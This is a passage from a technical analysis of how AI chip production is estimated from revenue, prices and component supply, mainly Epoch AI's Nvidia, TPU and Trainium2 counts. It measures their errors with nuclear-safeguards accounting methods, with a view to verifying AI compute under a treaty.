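A loss in a single year does increase the scatter. Suppose the SEID is 18 kg of uranium-235 and someone removes 75 kg, one significant quantity, during one of the ten years. The expected sample variance rises by 75²/10, or about 560 kg², and the standard deviation rises to about 30 kg. If the accountant then used past scatter to set a 5% alarm threshold, the threshold would be 49 kg instead of 30 kg, and the old theft would make a new one harder to detect.

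## Nvidia's chips: estimating production from revenue

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it has sold. Outsiders can estimate the number by dividing revenue by price, which gives the receipts in a chip balance. The revenue comes from company accounts and adds little error. The price is an estimate, and any error in it affects every chip count calculated from it, as with the assumed plutonium content at the mixed-oxide plant.

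Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes detailed estimates of this kind in its *AI Chip Sales* database and explains the calculation in its *Methodology*. The latest update was on 24 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. The calculations below use the model output of 28 January 2026, which covers sales from 2022 to late October 2025.

### From revenue to a number of chips

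Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into computing and networking. Computing brought in $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. A simplified version of Epoch AI's method for that year has three steps.

1. Remove software and cloud services, which Epoch AI puts at 1% to 4% of computing revenue. Taking 2.5% leaves $99.7 billion.
2. Split the rest by chip model, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors. The H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, accounted for about 13%, or $13 billion. Blackwell, a new generation of chips, brought in $11 billion. That leaves about $75.7 billion for the Hopper generation, which consists of the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory.
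3. Divide by the average price. At $28,200 per Hopper, the result is about 2.7 million chips.

Epoch AI does this for each quarter and estimates 2.67 million Hoppers for calendar year 2024. To estimate the uncertainty, it runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a software share, a product split and a price from their assumed ranges and calculates the number of chips each time. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results form a 90% interval.

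The table adds up the quarterly figures in Epoch AI's output. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 for China.

| Chips | Sum of medians | Sum of 5th percentiles to sum of 95th percentiles | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 1.02 million | 0.78 to 1.32 million | 0.32 million H100e |
| H100 and H200 | 4.31 million | 3.64 to 5.09 million | 4.31 million H100e |
| H800 | 0.12 million | 0.09 to 0.14 million | 0.12 million H100e |
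| H20 | 1.50 million | 1.18 to 1.89 million | 0.22 million H100e |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 2.54 million | 2.17 to 2.97 million | 6.41 million H100e |

Together these make about 9.5 million chips with a capacity of 11.4 million H100e. Blackwells are 27% of the chips but 56% of the capacity. Nvidia has sold many more chips since then. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a data graphic, gives its shipments for the whole last quarter of 2025 as 2.96 million H100e. Replacing the database's partial entry for October with that figure brings the total to about 13.6 million H100e by the end of 2025.

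### Turning a 90% interval into a standard deviation

An error budget needs standard deviations. In a normal distribution, the 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 standard deviations below and above the mean, so

standard deviation = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / 3.29

Epoch AI draws Nvidia's prices from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price is normal. This suits quantities that cannot be negative and whose errors are more naturally factors than dollar amounts. The relative standard deviation is then approximately

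ln(high price / low price) / 3.29

For Hoppers sold in 2024, the price range is $25,000 to $32,000, which gives an error of ln(1.28)/3.29, or 7.5%. The first formula also gives 7.5% of the midpoint, because the two formulas barely differ for an interval this narrow. The number of chips is revenue divided by price, so a 7.5% error in the price causes an error of about 7.5% in the number of chips, in the opposite direction.

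| Chip | Assumed price | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022 and 2023 | $10,000 to $15,000 | 12.3% |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000 to $35,000 | 7.9% |
| H100 and H200, 2024 | $25,000 to $32,000 | 7.5% |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000 to $30,000 | 9.4% |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000 to $15,000 | 12.3% |
| B200 | $33,000 to $42,000 | 7.3% |
| B300 | $38,000 to $49,000 | 7.7% |

These figures depend on the ranges, which rest on judgement. Epoch AI got its B200 range by widening a range of $35,000 to $40,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled", and says the narrower range would be reasonable as a middle-50% interval. The middle half of a normal distribution spans 1.35 standard deviations, so on that reading the standard deviation is 9.9% and the 90% interval is about $31,800 to $44,000, which is wider than the range in the model.

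A 90% interval is 3.29 sigma wide, and the detectable loss in the nuclear cases was also 3.29 sigma. The width of the interval is therefore the smallest discrepancy that the same test would reliably detect if the balance had no other error. For Hoppers, the interval in the first table is 1.45 million chips wide.

### Does the price error persist?

That width assumes that the errors in all the quarters are in the same direction. Suppose Nvidia sold 4 million Hoppers and the price was uncertain by 7.5% throughout. If the percentage error in the price was the same in every quarter, an estimate that was too high would make every quarter's count too low, and the total would have a standard deviation of 300,000 chips. If Nvidia sold equal numbers of chips in each of twelve quarters and the price errors were independent, they would partly cancel and the standard deviation would be 300,000/√12, or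 about 87,000.

Epoch AI's actual quarterly intervals are wider than the price range alone implies, because they include uncertainty about software and the product split. They cover fourteen calendar quarters, and production varied greatly from quarter to quarter. The next table applies three assumptions to these intervals.

| Assumption about Hopper errors | Standard deviation of the total | Discrepancy detected 95% of the time |
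|---|---|---|
| Independent in every quarter | 150,000 | 0.49 million |
| Shared within each year, independent between years | 290,000 | 0.95 million |
| Shared throughout | 440,000 | 1.45 million |

All three assumptions give the same interval for a single quarter, so the quarterly intervals alone cannot show which one the simulation makes. Calendar quarters give a hint, because most of them mix sales from two of Nvidia's fiscal quarters, which end in late January, April, July and October. About 54% of the Hoppers in the third calendar quarter of 2025 came from one fiscal quarter and 46% from the next. If the errors in the two were independent, the standard deviation for the calendar quarter would be about 9%. The published interval implies about 12%, the same as for October 2025, which lies within a single fiscal quarter. The table therefore treats the errors of neighbouring quarters as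 shared, but the same pattern would appear if Epoch AI had interpolated the percentiles directly, whatever its simulation assumed about prices.

The price evidence suggests that the error is largely shared across years. Epoch AI sets one price range per year for Hoppers, and many of the price reports it uses come from one research firm, SemiAnalysis, which estimated the H100's price at about $24,000 in both 2023 and 2024. If that firm's figures were too low in one year, they were probably too low in the next. Epoch AI also raised its 2024 and 2025 ranges for the same two reasons, possible revenue from servers and a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, so a mistake in that reasoning would affect both years. The best assumption for a balance probably lies between the last two rows.

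Anyone who uses the data can accidentally treat the errors in different quarters as independent. In an analysis of the chips' memory, Epoch AI samples each quarter's count from a log-normal distribution fitted to the published interval. If an accountant sampled each quarter separately this way and added the results, the total for Hoppers would have the smallest standard deviation in the table, even if the same price error affected every quarter.

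An error in price can also carry over from one chip to another. Epoch AI prices the B300 by adding 10% to 20% to its price range for the B200, so if the B200 price is too high, the B300 price will be too. The standard deviation for all Blackwells is 245,000 chips if the B200 and B300 price errors are fully shared, and 178,000 if they are independent. Both figures assume that errors are shared across quarters.

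### Servers and the product split

Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so part of its computing revenue comes from other components. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone. Another estimate, from 2023, put servers packaged by Nvidia at 20% of its data-centre revenue. Together, the estimates imply that other server parts made up about 5.5% of that revenue. Dividing all the revenue by the price of a bare chip would therefore overcount the chips by about 6%.

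The true excess is probably smaller, because Nvidia books some of those parts as networking. Epoch AI allows for the server premium by raising and widening the price range rather than modeling it separately. This is reasonable for a total, but it hides an error that may change over time. Most Blackwells go into 72-chip racks, and if Nvidia's share of the rack's value rises, an allowance based on older servers will become too small.

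The product split is the other large source of uncertainty. In the third quarter of 2024, the Hopper interval implies a standard deviation of 9.7%. The price range alone would give 7.5%, and the software share alone less than 1%. Because variances add, the remaining standard deviation is about 6%, and it comes mainly from the split.

An error in the split moves revenue from one chip to another. If Epoch AI attributed $5 billion of B200 revenue to Hoppers, it would count about 177,000 too many Hoppers and 135,000 too few B200s. The total number of chips would be only about 42,000 too high. But a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the estimate of computing capacity would be about 160,000 H100e too low. These errors have a negative covariance, so a budget that treated them as independent would overstate the uncertainty in the total number of chips.

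Nvidia's comments limit this error more in some quarters than in others. The company said that Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre computing revenue in the quarter ending in April 2025. It has never reported the H200 separately from the H100, so Epoch AI counts them together. The H200 may have raised the average Hopper price from late 2024, so not knowing the split between the two chips could cause an error in the estimated price.

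### Timing

Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that Nvidia sells chips at a constant rate within each fiscal quarter. If this assumption places 20,000 chips in September that Nvidia sold in October, it adds 20,000 to the third-quarter estimate and subtracts 20,000 from the fourth. The total for the two quarters is unchanged. Similarly, an error in the stock that ends one nuclear balance and starts the next cancels when the accountant adds the two balances.

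Timing errors affect a cumulative total only at the start and end of the period. Nvidia sold about 10,600 Blackwells a day in October 2025, according to the model, so moving the closing date by a week would change the total by about 74,000 chips, or 190,000 H100e. This is less than the standard deviation from a shared price error, but it grows with daily sales.

Timing errors are partly systematic. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. At that growth rate, about 64% of a quarter's sales fall in its first two months, compared with 67% if sales were constant. The method therefore tends to place sales slightly too early when they are growing.

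New products create another kind of cut-off problem. When Epoch AI published that finding, Nvidia had recently begun shipping Rubin, its next generation of chips, but Nvidia's latest accounts ended in July and included no Rubin sales. A chip balance for autumn 2026 based on those accounts would have left out the Rubin chips.

### Which chips count

Some discrepancies arise because two parties count different things. Epoch AI includes Nvidia's main data-centre chips but leaves out chips for gaming and self-driving cars, some of which can also run AI programs. Its count begins in 2022, so it omits older chips.

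The model also treats sales of the L40, a less powerful data-centre chip, as zero. The L40's revenue stays in the calculation, so the model converts it into Hoppers. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. At the model's average Hopper price for that year, this would add 65,000 to 98,000 H100s that Nvidia never made.

The largest difference in definition is between chips sold and chips installed. Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation, whether or not they are running. If installation took three months, about 970,000 of the 2.54 million Blackwells sold by late October 2025 would not yet have been in use, which is four times the standard deviation of the Blackwell total. An inspector who counted running chips and compared them with Epoch AI's total could mistake uninstalled chips for hidden ones.

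Epoch AI measures computing capacity by the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second at its rated peak. By this measure an H200 equals an H100, although it has more memory, and an H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. A treaty that used another measure could produce a different total for the same chips. More price data would not resolve this difference, so the parties would have to agree on a definition before they drew up the balance.

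### A coding error outside the interval

According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its Nvidia program had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the estimated number of chips too low.

The published intervals did not allow for this mistake. A simulation varies the inputs its designers consider uncertain, but it runs the same code every time. If the code used prices 10% above the intended ones, every simulated count would be about 9% too low, and the whole interval would shift down while looking just as precise. The mistake is like the clerk's misrecorded entry at a nuclear plant, which sigma-MUF also leaves out.

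After the correction, the model used the intended prices and appeared to give more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed. Epoch AI therefore raised its price assumptions slightly, which returned the cumulative Hopper estimate almost to its earlier value. The estimate was originally close to Nvidia's total partly because of the mistake, and it remains close partly because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit.

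The adjustment is defensible because a statement from the seller is probably better evidence than scattered press reports of prices, and a forecaster who wants the best single estimate should use both. But the Hopper estimate and Nvidia's figure are then no longer independent, so the gap between them is weak evidence of the size of the price error. The paired measurements that shared a faulty reference weight had the same problem.

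### Google's TPUs

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them in the way Nvidia does. It buys most of them from Broadcom, a chip company that arranges their production. There is no market price to look up, so Epoch AI estimates Google's payments from Broadcom's revenue and the price from what a chip costs to make:

number of chips = Google's payments × (1 − Broadcom's profit margin) / production cost per chip

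Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue, including networking, in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said custom AI chips made up 65% to 70% of such revenue, or roughly $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google. For 2025, Epoch AI gives no figure for Meta's spending and instead uses analysts' estimates and the growth of Google's investment to reach about $12 billion.

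The production cost is the combined cost of the processor, memory, packaging and smaller parts. For the v6e chip, it is between $1,600 and $1,900. Broadcom's margin is harder to establish. Epoch AI uses a central estimate of about 60%, with a range of 50% to 65%, based on remarks by Broadcom's managers and one bank's estimate. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

A small error in the margin has a large effect, because the number of chips depends on what is left after the margin. If the true margin is 55% instead of 60%, it leaves 45% instead of 40%, and Google received 12.5% more chips for the same money. The range of 50% to 65% implies a standard deviation of about 11% in the number of chips, and uncertainty in the v6e's production cost adds about 5%. The same misjudged margin could affect every TPU model and every quarter, so this error is likely to persist,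 as Nvidia's price error does.

Uncertainty about Google's payments and the mix of chip models widens the interval further. The estimate for the third quarter of 2025 is 729,000 v6e chips, with a 90% interval of 563,000 to 921,000. The standard deviation is about 15%, compared with 9% for B200s in the same quarter. The newer v7 had just entered production, and its estimate of 51,000 is uncertain by about a third. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000, while Epoch AI uses about $12,000. At $8,000, the same spending would buy 50% more chips than at $12,000.

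The mix of chip models affects the number of chips and their computing capacity differently, as Epoch AI's revision of 29 January 2026 shows. Epoch AI assumed faster changes from one TPU model to the next and lowered its range for Broadcom's margin, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5% and their estimated computing capacity by 36%. At Epoch AI's prices, $1 billion buys about 370,000 of the older v5e chips (74,000 H100e) or 244,000 v6e chips (226,000 H100e). Moving spending from v5e to v6e therefore lowers the number of chips by a third and triples the computing capacity.

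The mix is still changing quickly. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100e. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that the company had begun shipping another TPU model, the 8i, and OpenAI's first chip. Subtracting Meta's disclosed spending was enough to isolate most of Google's payments to Broadcom in 2024, but an estimate for 2026 must also separate out OpenAI's payments.

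## Checks on chip estimates: company disclosures and component supply

The intervals around Epoch AI's chip counts depend on judgements about prices, which need to be checked against other evidence. The IAEA estimates the errors in nuclear measurements by comparing an operator's figures with an inspector's. Analysts can similarly check chip estimates when a company discloses how many chips it has sold. They can also check whether factories made enough parts for the estimated number of chips.

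### Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 6 million Blackwells outside China through October. Epoch AI interprets the 6 million Blackwells as 3 million chips, because Nvidia was counting the two dies (pieces of silicon) in each Blackwell separately. The table compares these figures with the revenue model, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100e.

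| | Epoch AI's estimate | Nvidia's figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.31 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, in chips | 6.85 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in computing capacity | 10.7 million H100e | 11.5 million H100e | −7% |

The two errors nearly cancel in the number of chips, as they would if the model had assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hoppers. But that mistake would explain only about half of the Blackwell gap. Removing the 310,000 extra Hoppers would free about $9 billion, enough for about 230,000 Blackwells at the model's average price of roughly $39,000. The estimate would still be 230,000 short. Closing the rest of the gap would require a Blackwell price about 8% lower, roughly one standard deviation of the price error.

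Rounding adds its own error. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, the true number of Hoppers could be between 3.5 and 4.5 million. The formula for the rounding error of a scale's display then gives a standard deviation of 0.29 million, nearly as large as the gap. Rounding Blackwells to the nearest million dies means rounding to the nearest half million chips, which gives a standard deviation of 0.14 million. Combined with the 0.245 million from a persistent price error, this gives 0.28 million, so the Blackwell gap is 1.6 standard deviations, which is large but not extraordinary. Epoch AI doubts that rounding alone explains the gap, because 2.54 million chips contain 5.1 million dies, and a chief executive discussing sales would be more likely to round down than up.

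The close match for Hoppers is weak evidence, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper prices after seeing Nvidia's count. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hoppers. At $25,000 each, that would be about 5 million chips, a quarter more than Nvidia's count.

The two parties may have counted Blackwells over different periods. *NVIDIA at GTC October*, a summary of Huang's keynote, describes the 6 million as the number Nvidia expected to ship in the first five quarters of production. If the first was the quarter that ended in January 2025, when Blackwell revenue reached $11 billion, the fifth ended in January 2026. At the October 2025 rate of 10,600 a day, the model's estimate would have reached about 3.5 million Blackwells by then, which would make it 17% too high instead of 15% too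 low.

### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon designs the Trainium2 AI chip but rents out its computing power instead of selling it, so the number of chips can't be estimated by dividing sales revenue by price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which describes an earlier version of Epoch AI's method, estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed". The estimate was 79% too high, and even the bottom of the range was 43% too high.

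The estimate began with two data centres that Amazon had built for the AI company Anthropic. You and colleagues estimated that the sites held about 1.3 million chips and assumed that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI later reduced its figure for the two sites to about 1.03 million, which is 74% of Amazon's total. The first estimate had therefore overcounted the chips at the sites by 26%. Using a share of 52% instead of 74% inflated the total by another 42%, and the two errors together made the total 79% too high.

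If the range of 2 to 3 million is a 90% interval, its relative standard deviation is 12%, and the error was nearly five standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI had said that it trusted its Trainium estimates least. Most of its 90% intervals are wider, spanning a factor of about two, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 21%. Even with that larger value, the error was nearly three standard deviations.

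The bank Morgan Stanley had already made a better estimate in early 2025, based on Amazon's packaging capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. The bank forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. cited this forecast but thought it was too low. After the disclosure, Epoch AI put 2025 deliveries at about 1.1 million.

Amazon's number is also uncertain. The company said "over 1.4 million", the figure probably dates from February rather than December, and "landed" could mean delivered or running. Epoch AI suggests allowing about 10% for this uncertainty, far less than the original error.

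These three comparisons are too few to give a reliable standard deviation for chip estimates. The typical error (root mean square, on a logarithmic scale) is 13% for Hoppers and Blackwells alone and 35% with Trainium2 included. Even if the three errors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from about 20% to 130%. The estimates also come from two different methods, one based on revenue and one on data centres, so pooling them mixes different kinds of measurement error.

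### Other chipmakers and later disclosures

The Chinese chip designer Cambricon reports how many chips it makes and sells. Epoch AI calculates from the company's 2025 annual report that it made 25,042 chips in 2024. That is within the range of 25,000 to 26,000 that outside analysts had estimated for shipments of its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. But the same report implies that Cambricon sold 38,943 chips that year, 13,901 more than it made. Epoch AI assumes that the extra chips were cheap ones for small devices and that every chip made in 2024 was a Siyuan 590. If some of the extra chips were Siyuan 590s from older stock, sales of that chip were higher than the estimate.

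For Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, who disagree most about the product mix. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the research firm Bernstein projected 350,000 of each. The totals differ by 15%, but the computing capacity they imply differs by about 40% at Epoch AI's conversion rates. The US Commerce Department put the total at only 200,000 chips, perhaps because it left out chips made with foreign parts.

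Several headline figures since February 2026 have been in dollars, so they cannot be used to test an assumed price. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027. The scope of such figures can also be unclear. According to Wccftech, Nvidia had to explain that an earlier $500 billion forecast covered shipments over both 2025 and 2026 and included networking equipment.

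Amazon has come closer to giving a count. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, quotes the chief executive as saying that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is about 6,200 a day, or 560,000 a quarter, but it does not separate Trainium from other chips. In December, 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026) put the annualised revenue of Amazon's chip business above $25 billion. That business also includes general-purpose processors and networking chips, so its revenue cannot be converted into a number of Trainiums either. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own AI chips, which is too vague to use for measuring an estimator's error.

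### Two counts of TSMC's wafers

Chip factories make many dies on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. TSMC publishes its revenue from each generation of manufacturing technology but not the number of wafers. Epoch AI estimates the number of 3-nanometre wafers by dividing that generation's revenue by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. SemiAnalysis has published its own counts for the four quarters of 2025.

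| Quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI | SemiAnalysis | Gap | Price implied by SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 244,000 | 215,000 | +13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 302,000 | 285,000 | +6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 332,000 | 300,000 | +11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 400,000 | 385,000 | +4% | $20,800 |

Epoch AI's count is higher in all four comparisons, by 8.5% on average, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. If the gaps vary independently, their average has a standard error of 4.4/√4, or 2.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 15%. This suggests that the two methods differ systematically, by roughly the average gap, with random differences causing the scatter around it.

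Epoch AI's use of a fixed price could produce both the 8% gap and its changes from quarter to quarter, because TSMC's average price varies with its mix of customers and versions of the technology. If the true average for the year was about $21,600, Epoch AI's count would be 8% too high. If the average also changed between quarters, the gap would too. Epoch AI's 90% range for the price is $17,000 to $22,000, a relative standard deviation of 7.8%, so it should expect a gap of about this size.

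The four quarters share one assumed price, just as the four drums in an inspector's visit share one calibration, so they provide only one observation of the systematic error. Subtracting the random part, as in the drum example, gives a systematic standard deviation of 8.2%. Because this estimate rests on one observation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to more than 250%.

The gap also doesn't show which count is wrong. Epoch AI could be too high, SemiAnalysis could be too low, or both could be wrong in the same direction. Grubbs's method for separating two parties' errors would be of little use here, because the quarterly totals vary by about 70,000 wafers and the random errors by only about 13,000. A third independent count would help. If A, B and C are three counts with independent random errors, then

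random variance of A = [Var(A − B) + Var(A − C) − Var(B − C)] / 2

The true number of wafers cancels out of every difference between counts, so it does not matter how much that number varies from quarter to quarter. Estimating the systematic errors would still require several independent sets of assumptions, and an error common to all three counts would cancel too, so the differences would not reveal it.

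Even a perfect wafer count would be a poor check on AI chip estimates. The four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 10% of TSMC's advanced wafers in 2025, so an 8% error in the supply of wafers is nearly as large as all the wafers those designers used.

### From chips to components

AI chips use a much larger share of two other components, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins the dies and their memory on a common base. TSMC does this on wafers too, in a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* presents estimates of both for 2024 and 2025, and lists checking Epoch's chip counts as one use of these estimates.

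The calculation converts each chip count into the components that the chips required:

packaging wafers = chips / (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

memory cost = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte / packaging yield

The packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work. It appears in both formulas because a failed package also wastes the memory in it. Suppose a designer sells 1 million chips, a wafer holds 15 packages and 95% of them work. Those chips required about 70,200 packaging wafers. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, which cost $4,320 at $15 per gigabyte, or $4,550 after allowing for the same yield.

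Epoch AI adds up these requirements and subtracts them from the estimated supply. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates between analysts' year-end figures, which gives about 640,000 wafers for 2025. For memory, it uses a market size of $35 billion, estimated by the manufacturer Micron. The last column gives estimates by the market research firm TrendForce.

| Share of 2025 supply | Packaging | Memory | Memory (TrendForce) |
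|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 58.5% | 69% | 68% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% | 10% |
| Google | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Amazon | 7% | 6% | 8% |
| Remainder | 13% | 10% | 5% |

The remainder corresponds to the MUF. TrendForce's remainder is half of Epoch AI's, although their memory figures are similar and differ by only one percentage point for Nvidia. This is because a small percentage error in a large total becomes a large percentage error in the remainder. At $15 per gigabyte, Epoch AI's remainder of $3.5 billion would pay for the memory in about 800,000 B300s.

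Epoch AI says the remainder can include components for designers it doesn't track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Huawei, as well as unused capacity, suppliers' stocks and errors in its own estimates. The remainder is therefore not a count of hidden chips. In a nuclear balance, known uses and stocks would each have their own line, and the MUF would contain only what was left.

One large remainder matches a known event. In the last quarter of 2024, about 36% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, worth $2.65 billion, went to buyers or stocks outside the four designers. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory that quarter before US export controls took effect. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. In the next quarter the remainder fell to $940 million, or 15%. But it had been between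 roughly 32% and 36% throughout 2024, so the percentage alone would have shown little change when the stockpiling peaked.

Epoch AI also seems to set the remainder to zero when estimated use exceeds supply. A nuclear accountant would keep the negative value, because it shows at least one figure is wrong.

### Yield and timing errors

A wrong yield affects every chip of the same model in the same direction. If the yield in the example was 90% instead of 95%, the 1 million chips would have needed 74,100 packaging wafers, 5.6% more. The chips also share an assumed number of packages per wafer, which Epoch AI calculates from the dimensions of the chip and its memory. The memory estimate depends on an assumed price. If the true price was 10% higher than Epoch AI assumed and the market total stayed the same, the four designers' share would rise from 90% to 99%.

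Timing matters because factories use the components weeks before a designer sells the finished chip. Epoch AI assumes a lag of eight weeks for packaging and memory, and assigns two-thirds of each quarter's components to the quarter before. If sales rise from 100,000 chips in one quarter to 130,000 in the next, the method assigns components for 120,000 chips to the first quarter. If the true lag was twelve weeks, the figure should be about 128,000, or 6% more. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025, so a correction of that size would raise that share to 105%, which is impossible.

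Over a full year, most of these shifts cancel, so Epoch AI recommends relying on annual totals when a quarterly figure looks surprising. The choice of lag can still affect the annual result. Another Epoch AI calculation assumes that TSMC makes the dies 16 weeks before sale instead of 10, and treats packaging and stocks somewhat differently. In that calculation, the four designers account for about 12% of advanced wafers and over 90% of packaging, so the packaging remainder falls from 13% to less than 10%.

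Chips that a designer has made but not sold cause a related problem, because they have used packaging and memory but do not yet appear in sales. In January 2026 Nvidia held finished and unfinished goods worth $21.4 billion at cost. Epoch AI uses its estimates of production costs to convert the part related to AI chips into components. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites, the stocks included about 700,000 finished H200s, which equal 16% of all the Hoppers in Epoch AI's sales estimate. A chip balance must therefore specify whether it starts at the factory or at the sale.

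Epoch AI puts the probability that the four designers' estimated use exceeded supply in 2025 at about 5% for memory and nearly zero for packaging. If the errors are normal, 5% implies that the memory remainder has a standard deviation of about 6% of supply. The packaging probability looks too low if errors in Nvidia's chip counts persist throughout the year. A 9% error in those counts would change packaging use by 5.3% of supply, and the analysts' capacity figures have a standard deviation of about 4%. Combined as independent errors, these give a standard deviation of 6.7%. The 13% remainder would then be just under two standard deviations above zero, and the probability would be about 3%.

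### Why the component balance is not an independent check

The component balance uses the chip counts it is meant to check, because Epoch AI bases its component estimates on its own chip sales data (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). If Epoch AI counts too few Nvidia chips, it also underestimates the packaging and memory they use, and the balance still closes with a larger remainder.

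The supply figures and the chip estimates come from different sources, so the balance can sometimes reveal an overcount. If the estimated chips needed more memory than the world produced, at least one of the figures would have to be wrong. But the remainder is large enough to hide serious mistakes, including the worst known error in these chip counts. The original Trainium2 estimate included 2 million chips for 2025, which was later corrected to 1.1 million. Using the original figure would raise Amazon's share of packaging from about 7% to 12.5%, and the total for the four designers from 87% to about 93%. For memory, the total would rise from 90% to 95%. Both totals would stay below 100%, so neither check would have caught the error.

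The balance also cannot settle the disagreement over the number of Blackwells, because the memory supply is large enough for either 2.54 million or 3 million. The additional 460,000 would need $1.3 billion to $2 billion of memory, depending on the model, which would reduce the memory remainder from 10% to between 4% and 6%.

Data on each designer's share of packaging would make a better test. Morgan Stanley's forecast came close for Trainium2 because it used Amazon's own allocation at TSMC instead of the world total. Epoch AI similarly compares its estimates of each designer's packaging wafers with those of the bank JP Morgan. Its estimate for AMD was 9% higher than the bank's for 2024 and 6% higher for 2025. Its estimate for Google was 27% lower for 2024 and 16% lower for 2025. Each designer's difference has the same sign in both years, which suggests systematic errors. The differences may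 also come from definitions, because JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's packaging, including any for Meta's chips. The bank does not publish its method, so its figures may depend partly on the same company revenues as Epoch AI's.

Comparing figures that share inputs is still a good way to catch arithmetic mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its separate estimates of who owns AI chips. It had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a residual category, which added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the total. After the correction, the ownership total agreed with the sales total. That agreement confirms the subtraction but not the chip prices, because a wrong price would affect both totals equally.

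### What target values for chips would require

Chip target values, like the ITVs for nuclear measurements, would give the random and systematic errors that a competent estimator should achieve with each method, such as dividing revenue by price or counting chips in data centres. An accountant could use them to set an alarm threshold without relying on the estimator's own uncertainty interval.

The IAEA has decades of paired data, but only a handful of pairs exist for chip estimates. If all six designers in Epoch AI's database published their unit sales every quarter, they would provide 24 pairs a year, enough to begin estimating the random errors. But if Epoch AI kept one price or margin assumption per designer for the whole year, those pairs would give only six observations of the systematic error. The 95% confidence interval for its standard deviation would then run from 0.64 to 2.2 times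 the sample value. Thirty independent observations would narrow that interval to between 0.8 and 1.34 times the sample value. Collecting them would take at least five years, and longer if the same price error persisted from one year to the next or if each method needed its own target value.

The estimator would also have to record each estimate before the company disclosed its number, and keep the original after correcting the model. Epoch AI's records preserve the first Trainium2 figure, so the size of that error is known. The Hopper estimate already uses some of Nvidia's information. Epoch AI now also uses Amazon's figure of 1.4 million as its main evidence for Trainium2, which improves the estimate but means the two figures are no longer an independent pair.

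The disclosures would need to be more precise than a round number in a keynote. Each would need to include an exact count for every chip model, give a closing date, and specify whether the count covers chips made, delivered or installed. Cambricon's annual report comes closest, though it combines all the company's products. Under an agreement to limit AI training, companies could give such counts to inspectors in confidence.

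The company's count must also be right for a comparison with its disclosure to measure the estimator's error, and a company that wanted to hide chips could leave them out. Inspectors would therefore need to compare estimates with records that the company does not control, such as customs data. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a database that uses customs data to estimate where AI chips end up. These data would provide a separate check only if converting them to chip counts did not rely on the same assumed prices as the original estimates.

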